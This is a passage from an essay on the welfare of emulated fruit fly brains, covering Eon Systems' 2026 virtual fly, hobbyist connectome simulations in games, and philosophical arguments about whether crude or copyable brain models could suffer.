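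Accuracy might also make no difference to whether software feels. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, whereas a duplicate is governed by the same relevant causal processes. If feeling requires those processes, the concern about suffering would shift to hardware built to work like neurons, as it would on Tononi and Koch's view.

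A single accuracy score doesn't show that some details matter more than others. A team could try to restore inhibition and the brain's own painkillers before adding whatever makes feeling more likely, although nobody yet knows how to sort the details this way. Makers who follow Linssen and Koene's method would add details according to their cost and their effect on test scores, and would stop when the budget ran out. They could easily stop near the accuracy at which the risk is highest.

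## Eon Systems' virtual fruit fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but it did not publish the kind of test results that Linssen and Koene would want. Its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video on X in which a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, and eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then called it a real uploaded animal and said that people who build such beings have to care about them. Other supporters of emulation objected strongly to the word "uploaded" but said much less about whether builders have to care about such beings.

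### How the system works

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system as a combination of parts that other researchers had already published. The brain model, by Philip Shiu, who also worked on Eon's team, and colleagues, has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It moves inside MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces and contacts. A model of the fly's visual system, by Lappalainen and colleagues, predicts how 64 types of visual cell would respond to the virtual scene. Eon passes those responses to the matching neurons in the brain model.

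Every neuron in the brain model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the standard form of that model, the voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_i(t)$$

Here $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage the neuron returns to when nothing stimulates it, $\tau$ sets how quickly it returns, and $I_i$ is the total input from other neurons, expressed as a voltage. When neuron $j$ fires, it raises $I_i$ if its connection to neuron $i$ is excitatory and lowers it if the connection is inhibitory, in proportion to the connection strength $w_{ij}$. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, neuron $i$ fires and its voltage drops back.

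Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest and $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input of 14 millivolts makes the neuron fire after $20 \ln 2 \approx 14$ milliseconds. An input of 6 millivolts never makes it fire, because the leak cancels the input before the voltage reaches the threshold. If the input stops, the voltage loses more than 99 percent of its distance from rest within 100 milliseconds, so a single model neuron retains almost nothing of earlier input. Any lasting state, such as persistent pain, would have to come from groups of neurons that kept exciting one another.

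The brain and body take turns. Eon's software calculates the brain's response to what the body senses, simulates the body for 15 milliseconds, and repeats this about 67 times per simulated second. Grooming shows how a full loop works:

1. Virtual dust collects on the fly, and the software activates the touch-sensitive neurons of its antennae.
2. Their signals spread through the modelled wiring to a few *descending neurons*, the cells that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Earlier experiments had shown that these particular cells can make a living fly groom its antennae.
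3. When they fire, the software turns their activity into a command for a controller that already knows the grooming movements, and the forelegs brush the antennae.
4. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the new input goes to the brain model in the next round.

Other behaviours work in the same way. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 steer the fly, oDN1 sets its forward speed, and the motor neuron MN9 makes it feed. Invisible taste cues guide it to the banana. The video also shows much activity in the visual system, but Eon Systems calls this somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

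### What Eon left out

A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, and Eon uses only a handful of them. Eon's engineers also set by hand how strongly each sensation drives the brain and how strongly the brain drives the body. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. It warns that the result does not prove that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

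The brain model also has almost no learning, hormones or internal state. A living fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry, but the model responds the same way however much it has eaten, so it cannot be hungry or full in any ordinary sense. It forms no memory of having been covered in dust.

Which sensory inputs Eon included matters just as much for the fly's welfare. None of the inputs Eon describes signals an injury, but it says it can activate the neurons for bitter tastes, which flies avoid. In the brain model without a body, neurons that detect an approaching object also activate neurons involved in escape, though Eon had not yet given the body an escape response. If anything in this model could feel unpleasant, these pathways are the most likely sources.

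### The promise of care

Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in a thread posted on 8 March, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He said nobody knows what its experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". He added that anyone who builds this technology must "care about the beings you create with it", starting "at the smallest scale".

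This is close to Sandberg's position, since Andregg admits he doesn't know whether the fly feels and proposes to look after it anyway. According to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he went further when a reporter asked whether he stood by his claim, saying that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and that it can smell, see and taste. Eon's technical post gives little support for this. The activity Andregg counts as seeing is the part Eon itself calls decorative, and a model can respond to a chemical without experiencing it.

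The technical post came out two days after the thread and doesn't mention the fly's experience or the rich environment. It says Eon was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, which it expected to share in the "medium-term future" after asking others for comments. Eon described the framework only as a way to specify fidelity, but it could protect emulations if it linked each level of fidelity to a standard of care. This would suit Andregg's view, since he told The Verge that he thinks of uploading as having different levels.

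A richer environment may do little for this fly. Sandberg suggested enrichment as a remedy for boredom, but an animal has to retain something of its past to be bored. A model without learning or internal state would only receive more varied stimulation. Eon could do more by recording how long each version of the model runs, including the runs that never appear in a video, and by asking its engineers for a reason before they activate the bitter-taste or threat-detecting neurons. Both measures would take little effort and would be useful practice for emulating larger animals.

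That practice may soon matter, because Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The schedule looks very optimistic. Schons expects even an accurate fly to take three to eight years, and Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks the most scientifically grounded path to emulation starts with a small worm. Asked about mapping a human brain, Andregg said that scanning is a known engineering problem and that modelling the neurons is the biggest uncertainty. If the same is true of mice, Eon could have a good map of a mouse brain long before it could build a good model from it. It would then probably run many faulty versions of an animal that almost everyone believes can feel.

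*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint posted on the same day as Andregg's thread, argues that Eon's fly and the planned mouse turn digital suffering from a philosophical question into something researchers can measure. An emulated mouse would make some things easier to measure, such as whether the circuits active in a frightened mouse are also active in the copy. But two people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether software feels anything.

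### How other supporters of emulation reacted

Kenneth Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. He said the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim to have uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. He also called the video and the claim misleading and accused Eon of trying to "steal" a victory that belongs to future researchers. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes these remarks and adds that other experts expressed similar views in private.

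Eon Systems lists Sandberg and Hanson among its advisers. Sandberg said it would be exciting to see what worked and what didn't, since both would be informative. His comment is about the science and neither endorses the word "uploaded" nor addresses how anyone should treat the fly, although he had argued since 2014 that the treatment of emulated animals matters. According to Mindplex, Hanson reposted Hayworth's criticism, which suggests he sympathizes with it but is weaker evidence than a statement of his own.

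The most detailed objection is that much of the behaviour came from the simulated body rather than the brain model. NeuroMechFly's controllers already contain the movements for walking and grooming, so the brain model only has to select a movement and adjust it. The Carboncopies Foundation calls this a "puppet effect". It argues that the controllers turn even noisy or badly timed signals into a tidy step, and that a random number generator or the brain of another species could produce behaviour that looked like a fly's. Eon's simple virtual environment makes such behaviour easier to produce, because there may be only one sensible action at any moment.

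The example of a random generator is a little too strong, since random signals would not reliably start the grooming when dust appeared. A very short program would, however. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique that circulated about two weeks after the video, proposes one that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. Its video would look much the same. The critique also points out that a living fly has about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's system includes none of these neurons.

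Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation excludes this case, because the right behaviour comes from the output function, which here is the body's controllers. The video is therefore very weak evidence about the brain model. A better test would put dust and sugar in front of the fly at the same time and compare its choices with those of living flies. The test would then be repeated with the short program in place of the brain.

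The objection doesn't apply to the feeding result of Shiu and colleagues, because their model had no body to correct its mistakes. Andregg is right that the wiring carries information about behaviour. But Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, told The Verge that Eon's technical post didn't explain Andregg's figure of "91% behavior accuracy", and noted that the virtual fly does not fly.

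Andregg's main defence is that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that the model by Shiu and colleagues would then have been a partial upload before Eon used it, as would any brain model based on real wiring. This is a good argument against using "upload" so loosely, but it does little to undermine the case for degrees of fidelity, which the field needs in some form because every emulation will be incomplete for a long time.

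### What the criticism means for the fly's welfare

If Eon has not uploaded a fly, there is less reason to worry about what its model feels, but some of the critics' arguments matter much more to that question than others. One argument is that the model matches no individual fly. The Verge describes it as a composite of data from several animals, and the Carboncopies Foundation says that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths is generic. This settles whether Eon has made an upload, but it is almost irrelevant to welfare, because a generic fly brain could feel as much as a copy of a particular fly's brain.

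The simplified neurons and missing chemistry matter more. If feeling depends on neuromodulators or on the complex electrical behaviour of real cells, this model lacks something necessary for feeling. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain of the fly. A functionalist has good reason to doubt that this model feels what a fly feels, though nobody can yet say which of the missing details feeling requires.

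The argument about the body weakens the case that the brain model suffers, because the short program would make the virtual fly rub its antennae whether or not the model felt an itch. It also strengthens the case for caution, because calm behaviour could hide distress. If the controllers turn disordered signals into smooth steps, the fly might walk steadily towards a banana while the brain model was in a state of constant alarm. Finding out would require looking at the brain model's activity directly, which the foundation already recommends for judging accuracy.

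If Andregg believes that his company has made a conscious animal, he has a reason to protect it even if he is wrong. Similarly, a person who thinks that a sack may contain a live kitten should not throw the sack into a river, even if it turns out to be full of straw. The critics can therefore consistently tell Andregg that he is probably wrong and that he should act on his belief until he changes his mind.

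How much Andregg owes the fly depends on how likely he thinks it is to be conscious. Suppose Eon ran 100 copies for 30 days, or 72,000 hours. If the model had a 1 percent chance of being conscious, the expected amount of fly experience would be 720 hours. If it were more likely than not to be conscious, as Andregg's remark to The Verge implies, the figure would be more than 36,000 hours. Most of that time might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but a company that believed the higher figure should want to know whether that was so.

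Eon could answer critics of the word "uploaded" by calling the fly a research platform, as its technical post already does. Its promise of care might then disappear along with the claim that prompted it, even though the model would be the same. Eon could avoid this by basing its promise on the chance that the model feels something, which doesn't require it to be an upload.

### Treating the model like a living fly

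Under Sandberg's principle of assuming the most, which he also describes as a principle of analogy, Eon should treat its model as if it had a fruit fly's mental properties unless there is evidence to the contrary. Critics have listed many differences between the model and a fly. On the stricter reading of the principle, a difference counts as contrary evidence only if finding it in a living animal would suggest that the animal was unconscious.

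Most of the differences fail this test. A fly that could not learn would still be treated as a fly, and the patient H.M. was plainly conscious though he could not form new memories. A fly whose brain was cut off from its nerve cord would be badly disabled, but the brain might still be working. The missing neuromodulators are better evidence, because some of them keep the brain awake in living animals, and a brain without them might have no equivalent of being awake.

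The equation for the model neuron suggests another piece of evidence. A neuron that starts at its resting voltage and receives no input stays there, so a network of such neurons is silent until something stimulates it, unless its makers add background activity. Living brains are active even at rest. If Eon's model does fall silent between stimuli, it lacks organised activity during those periods, which in an animal would suggest unconsciousness. This evidence doesn't apply while the virtual fly is walking and tasting, because signals are then travelling through the model in an organised way.

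The evidence therefore favours exempting the model but does not quite settle the matter, so a cautious laboratory would apply the rule. Doing so would require almost nothing, since living fruit flies have so little protection themselves. Nothing in the demonstration Eon describes would break the rule, and the rich environment Andregg promised would be more than it requires.

A mouse built by the same methods would require very different treatment. With 70 million simple neurons and no neuromodulators, there would be the same reasons for doubt, but if they again didn't settle the matter, Eon would owe the model the care that a laboratory owes a living mouse. This includes review before the work begins, pain relief and a point at which to stop. Pain relief would be the hardest to provide, because simulated drugs would have no brain chemistry to act on.

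## The fruit fly demonstrations of September 2026 and the case for dismissing the risk

Six months after Eon Systems showed its virtual fly, hobbyists were running models of fly nervous systems on their own computers. They used a map that HHMI Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, released with Google Research and other partners on 3 September 2026. The map covers the brain and nerve cord of one adult male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons of about 11,700 types. The project took ten years and required 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) presents the map as a way to compare male and female brains in detail.

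Modellers could also use the new map to follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles, because it keeps the connections through the neck intact. Patrick Mineault, who hopes to use virtual brains in neuroscience, thinks the nerve cord could change simulation a great deal, because it lets people connect a model brain to a virtual body. Eon's fly had no nerve cord. The new map was also free to download.

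### What people built

On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, posted a video of a fly in the game *Minecraft*. He had built it in two days with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Events in the game stimulate the fly's simulated sensory neurons, and the resulting activity influences what the fly does next. *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), a Chinese survey of the craze from 虎嗅网, lists other flies that parked cars, carved kebabs and posted on LinkedIn. By the end of the month there were hundreds of demonstrations. One of them, DesktopFly, puts a fly on a Mac's screen. Its developer, DenisSergeevitch, describes it in *desktop-fly* as a live simulation of an earlier map of a female fly's brain.

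These programs are easy to copy. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that one *Minecraft* version stores its whole wiring diagram in a compressed file of about 23 megabytes. Programs built from the same animal can also be quite different networks. The *Minecraft* version has about 6.3 million connections because it ignores any with fewer than five synapses, while another model has 25.6 million, according to its builder in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026).

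Some of the builders included punishment. Gizmodo reports that Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, was training a fly model to play the shooting game *Doom*. Whenever the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells of a type called PPL101. In living flies, these cells help the animal learn to avoid a smell that was paired with an electric shock.

A laboratory game, listed by game.press as *FLYBRAIN LAB*, lets players punish the fly. They get a brain in a tank and two buttons, "dopamine" and "shock". According to the advertisement, the fly works eagerly when happy, may sabotage its tasks when offended, and remembers its punishments. The game's figure of 139,255 neurons matches FlyWire's map of the female brain. A standard integrate-and-fire model with fixed synapses can't store a memory of a punishment, so the makers must have added either a way for the model to learn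 or ordinary game code that produces the moods, in which case the moods are no more real than a cartoon character's.

Some viewers felt sorry for the flies. One commenter on Smith's video asked people to imagine being a simulated fly that can't smell anything. A Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly.

### Mineault's reply

Mineault answered such worries on 14 September by saying that nobody has uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that there is no fly "Torment Nexus" (internet slang for a terrible invention that somebody builds despite the warnings of science fiction). He enjoyed the demonstrations and was glad that the public was taking an interest in connectomes.

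Mineault's main technical point is that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensing to acting. The creator of a fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, said it had overlearned one track and couldn't play others. The fly makes little use of what it sees. Some other builders train a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program can produce most of the behavior. Others train the connectome itself by backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. Mineault finds these projects fun but thinks the connectome is irrelevant to them.

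This is good evidence that nobody has uploaded a fly. It is weaker evidence that the models aren't conscious, because a network might feel something without steering anything. The claim that nobody is tormenting flies depends on the models not being conscious, so it is no more certain. Mineault is probably right about all three claims, but he states them with equal confidence even though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

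### Webb's unease

In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) agrees that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't picture it trapped in a software prison. The demonstrations still caused Webb "moral queasiness", and Webb tries to work out why.

Webb thinks sentience comes in degrees, with ants only just above rocks, and gives two reasons for granting the connectome a little moral weight. The first is that it comes from a living animal and its pattern captures something essential about that animal. The second is that it may be an ancestor of sentient software. Webb guesses that the first sentient AI will be a small program that runs continuously and guides its own learning, and that its design might come from a working connectome such as the fly's, but admits that this is highly speculative.

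Webb worries mostly about habits. People who don't respect a map taken from a fly may not respect one taken from a cat or a human baby either. Webb wants people to begin practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness in small ways, but thinks it would be absurd to stop the experiments when laboratories have used countless living flies. Webb likewise thinks eating meat is acceptable as long as one doesn't take it for granted.

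Gratitude doesn't help the fly, whether or not it can suffer, so the case for it depends on its effect on people. Players have shot characters in *Doom* for decades without, as far as anyone can tell, becoming crueller to animals, which suggests that they can distinguish between the two. However, people may keep treating emulations as game characters after the models have become good enough to feel. Sandberg had a similar worry about how institutions classify simulations.

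### Whether the brain model is in control

People who say that the virtual flies feel nothing may think that the brain model doesn't control what viewers see, that real flies feel nothing either, that the model is too crude, or that software which can be copied can never feel. Some of these reasons would not apply to an emulated mouse.

The point about control is decisive for *FlyJack*, in which a simulated fly plays blackjack. Its maker turned the cards into smells, so that the player's total and the dealer's card set how fast certain smell neurons fire, from 20 to 150 spikes a second. A trained formula reads the fly's decision from the brain's response. But the maker ran these simulations in advance, five for each decision, and the game only replays them. The leg movements are scripted animations. No brain model runs while somebody plays, so playing more hands could not add any suffering,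 even if the original simulations had contained some.

In *A real fly brain*, which runs in a web browser, the brain model determines where the fly goes, but a shortcut in the program moves the body. If the user switches the shortcut off, the fly turns on the spot and gets almost nowhere, so its walking isn't evidence of a working fly brain. But its failure to walk without the shortcut is very weak evidence about whether the network feels anything, just as paralysis is weak evidence about whether a patient does.

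Once a builder has trained the network by changing its connections to improve a game score, it is no longer a copy of any fly's brain. It is then unclear how to apply Sandberg's rule of treating an emulation like its original, and people can't use what they know about flies to decide whether to worry about the network suffering.

The model in *Fly Rig Anatomy* does have a feedback loop. A webcam stimulates the model's motion-detecting neurons, and the activity of its leg-control neurons sets the speed of a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine then stimulate the neurons that carry signals about balance and leg position. The loop repeats every 20 milliseconds of simulated time. According to the model's builder, two similar programs that play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64* lack this feedback from the body.

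This doesn't contradict Mineault, who wrote about most demonstrations, not all of them. Rules written by the builder still convert camera images into neural activity and neural activity into motor speeds, and a closed loop doesn't show that the machine moves as a fly would. But anyone who dismisses the risk only because demonstrations lack a closed loop needs a different reason in this case, because this one has a closed loop.

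### Whether flies feel

If living flies feel nothing, an accurate copy of one presumably feels nothing either. This argument would apply to every fly model, however accurate, and proponents could use it without deciding whether software can feel.

The evidence doesn't justify much confidence that flies feel nothing. Bruno van Swinderen of the University of Queensland set out to learn whether they have any awareness by putting them in virtual reality and recording the electrical activity in their brains. Cosmos' *Insect consciousness* describes one experiment in which a fly hangs in front of a screen, and every few seconds a panel lights up at random on the left or the right. An electrode in the fly's brain registers a pulse of activity when the pattern is unusual.

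UC San Diego researchers also used virtual reality, along with genetic changes and live brain imaging, in a study published in 2022. They report that fruit flies have attention, working memory and abilities resembling conscious awareness. They watched a memory form and fade in the fly's brain, and found that distraction disturbed it.

The results show further similarities between flies and the animals that people already believe are conscious, so they count somewhat against flatly denying that flies feel. They aren't proof, because a burglar alarm also responds to unusual events, and a system might hold a memory for a few seconds without experiencing anything.

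Even if flies feel nothing, that argument is of limited use to the field because it covers only flies and similar animals. Eon plans to emulate a mouse next, and almost nobody would defend that project by claiming that mice feel nothing.

### Whether the models are too crude

The same experiments give the best reason for thinking that today's models feel nothing. In the screen experiment, the flashes come seconds apart, far longer than a typical model neuron retains its input. Unless groups of neurons keep one another active, the model can't compare a flash with earlier ones, so it can't detect unusual patterns. If its synapses are also fixed, it probably couldn't form the memories that the San Diego researchers observed. Anyone who takes such experiments as evidence that flies feel would therefore have a specific reason to doubt that these models do.

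This is better than calling the models simple, because researchers could check it. They could show the model the same flashes and see whether its activity changed when the pattern did. If it didn't, that would remove one of the main reasons for thinking the model might feel something, though a change wouldn't prove that it did.

But even a crude model may preserve some of the relevant organisation. Mineault describes a ring of neurons that works as the fly's compass. As the fly turns, the wiring moves activity around the ring to track which way it is facing. Mineault also thinks wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning matters more in the cortex of mammals. If so, a model with the right wiring could have more of a fly's mental life than its simple neurons suggest. On the Carboncopies Foundation's theory, consciousness requires a model of the world with oneself in it. A compass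 is only a small part of that, and it may not work in a simulation that gives every neuron the same settings.

The crudeness of the fruit fly demonstrations is only a temporary reason for dismissing the risk. Mineault reports that people are already experimenting with more realistic learning and behaviour, and each improvement weakens that reason. The builders are unlikely to notice when it no longer justifies dismissing the risk unless somebody has decided beforehand what to look for.

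Emulation advocates who played down the risk before 2026 mostly argued that the simulations were too crude to suffer. Sandberg's reassurance about the network he deleted rested on this argument, and apparently so did his lack of worry about the simulations of 2014. The Carboncopies Foundation's complaint about the role of the body in Eon's demonstration belongs with the argument about control. But the foundation was denying that Eon had uploaded a fly, which is different from denying that the model could feel.

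Advocates seem to have made little use of the other two reasons. Logan Collins and Eon's Michael Andregg take consciousness in emulated insects seriously rather than denying that flies feel. The argument about copying comes from people who don't advocate emulation.

### Whether software that can be copied can feel

Scott Aaronson made a tentative version of this argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). In quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown state. Aaronson explores the idea that brains amplify tiny quantum events, so that nobody could copy a brain perfectly or fully predict what it will do. Ordinary software has no such limits. He says this picture is sensible and that experiments could refute it, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

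Aaronson uses the idea to explain why deleting an emulated person might be less serious than killing a human. He opposes irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, and thinks it is worse when they are harder to replace. In his view, deleting one of many copies destroys little, but deleting the last one should count as murder because it deprives everyone else of something unique. He considers it an advantage that people can apply this rule without settling whether emulations are conscious.

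The rule therefore doesn't show that emulations can't suffer, and it gives them little protection if they can. If an owner hurts an emulation for an hour and then restores it from a backup, the only loss under the rule is the memory of that hour, which few people would call a valuable store of knowledge.

Taylor Belrose, a former researcher on the inner workings of AI systems, goes much further in *AIs are not people* (2026), arguing that AI can never be conscious or have moral status, however intelligent it becomes. Belrose contrasts software, which people can copy, reset and rerun endlessly, with a living thing, which is a unique individual that organises itself and changes irreversibly. The essay is about AI in general, but its argument covers any emulation that runs as an ordinary program.

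Belrose once assumed that advanced AI could be conscious, but changed position partly because of what that seemed to imply. Software with rights could multiply until it outnumbered humans, and if it also had feelings, people might even have a duty to replace themselves with digital minds, which could live well on fewer resources. These are good reasons to be careful about giving software rights, but they aren't evidence about whether it feels. Similarly, Aaronson thinks the paradoxes of copyable minds make it important to ask whether minds can be copied, but can't show that copying is impossible.

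Belrose also argues that a thing's history can matter, as when people distinguish a real photograph from an AI fake. The example is weaker when applied to emulations than to chatbots, because an emulation gets its structure from an actual brain, which grew and organised itself, just as a real photograph gets its image from light from an actual scene. Belrose could answer that a photograph of a fire gives off no heat. That reply depends on whether feeling is more like heat, which requires a particular physical process, or more like the information in the picture. This is the old dispute about functionalism, and the fact that software can be copied doesn't settle it.

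The claim about copying would also imply that if biologists learned to freeze a fly, duplicate it exactly and restart both, the first fly had never felt anything. Few people would accept that. Nobody doubts that surgical patients are conscious beings just because cooling can pause their brain activity. Copying does raise puzzles, but whether something is in pain seems to depend much more on what is happening in it at the time than on whether it could be copied.

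### What people who hope to be uploaded can deny

If Belrose is right, no emulation can suffer, and nobody can survive as an upload that runs as an ordinary program. A person who hopes to wake up in a computer needs the upload to be conscious, since a copy that felt nothing would preserve their behaviour but not their experience. According to Gizmodo, Eon believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious. People who hold this view can't argue that software never feels, so they can dismiss the suffering of early emulations only by arguing that a particular copy is too crude to feel or that the original animal doesn't feel.

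Other supporters can more easily accept that emulations would feel nothing. Mineault wants a virtual fly for neuroscience, and it would serve that purpose even if it felt nothing. People who want emulations for AI safety need them to act on human values, and an unconscious copy might do that just as well.

For those who do hope to survive, a confident dismissal requires a surprisingly strong belief about crudeness. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that software can feel and a 10 percent chance that flies feel if it can. Let $c$ be the chance that a particular model is accurate enough to feel if both are true. The chance that the model feels is

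$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times c = 0.08c$$

To put this below one in a million, the person has to put $c$ below one in 80,000. A value that low may be reasonable for a network that gives every neuron the same settings. It would be harder to defend for a model that also learned, had working brain chemistry and passed the tests that van Swinderen gives to flies.

Small differences in $c$ matter because of how many people run these models. *Fly Rig Anatomy* reports that its model runs at 1.46 times real time on a home graphics card, so one computer could produce 35 hours of simulated fly life a day. A thousand such computers would produce about a million hours in a month. The expected amount of fly experience in that month would be about one hour if $c$ is one in a million, and about 1,000 hours if $c$ is one in a thousand.

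People who dismiss the risk because the fly models are crude have to apply the same standard to the uploads they want. David Dalrymple expected a kind of upload that couldn't form new memories. Anyone who would count such an upload as a surviving person can't exempt a fly model merely because its synapses never change. Aurelia Song, who thinks preserving a brain's structure preserves the person, can more easily exempt the fly model, because the structure Song wants to preserve includes proteins that the fly's wiring diagram omits. But Song would then need to explain which of those proteins matter for feeling and which matter only for memory and character.

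Someone could avoid explaining why a faulty fly emulation wouldn't suffer by insisting that flies feel nothing, but they could hardly insist on that for mice. If they accept that mice feel and expect an accurate human upload to be conscious, they have to explain which missing features would keep a faulty mouse emulation from suffering, preferably before anyone builds one.
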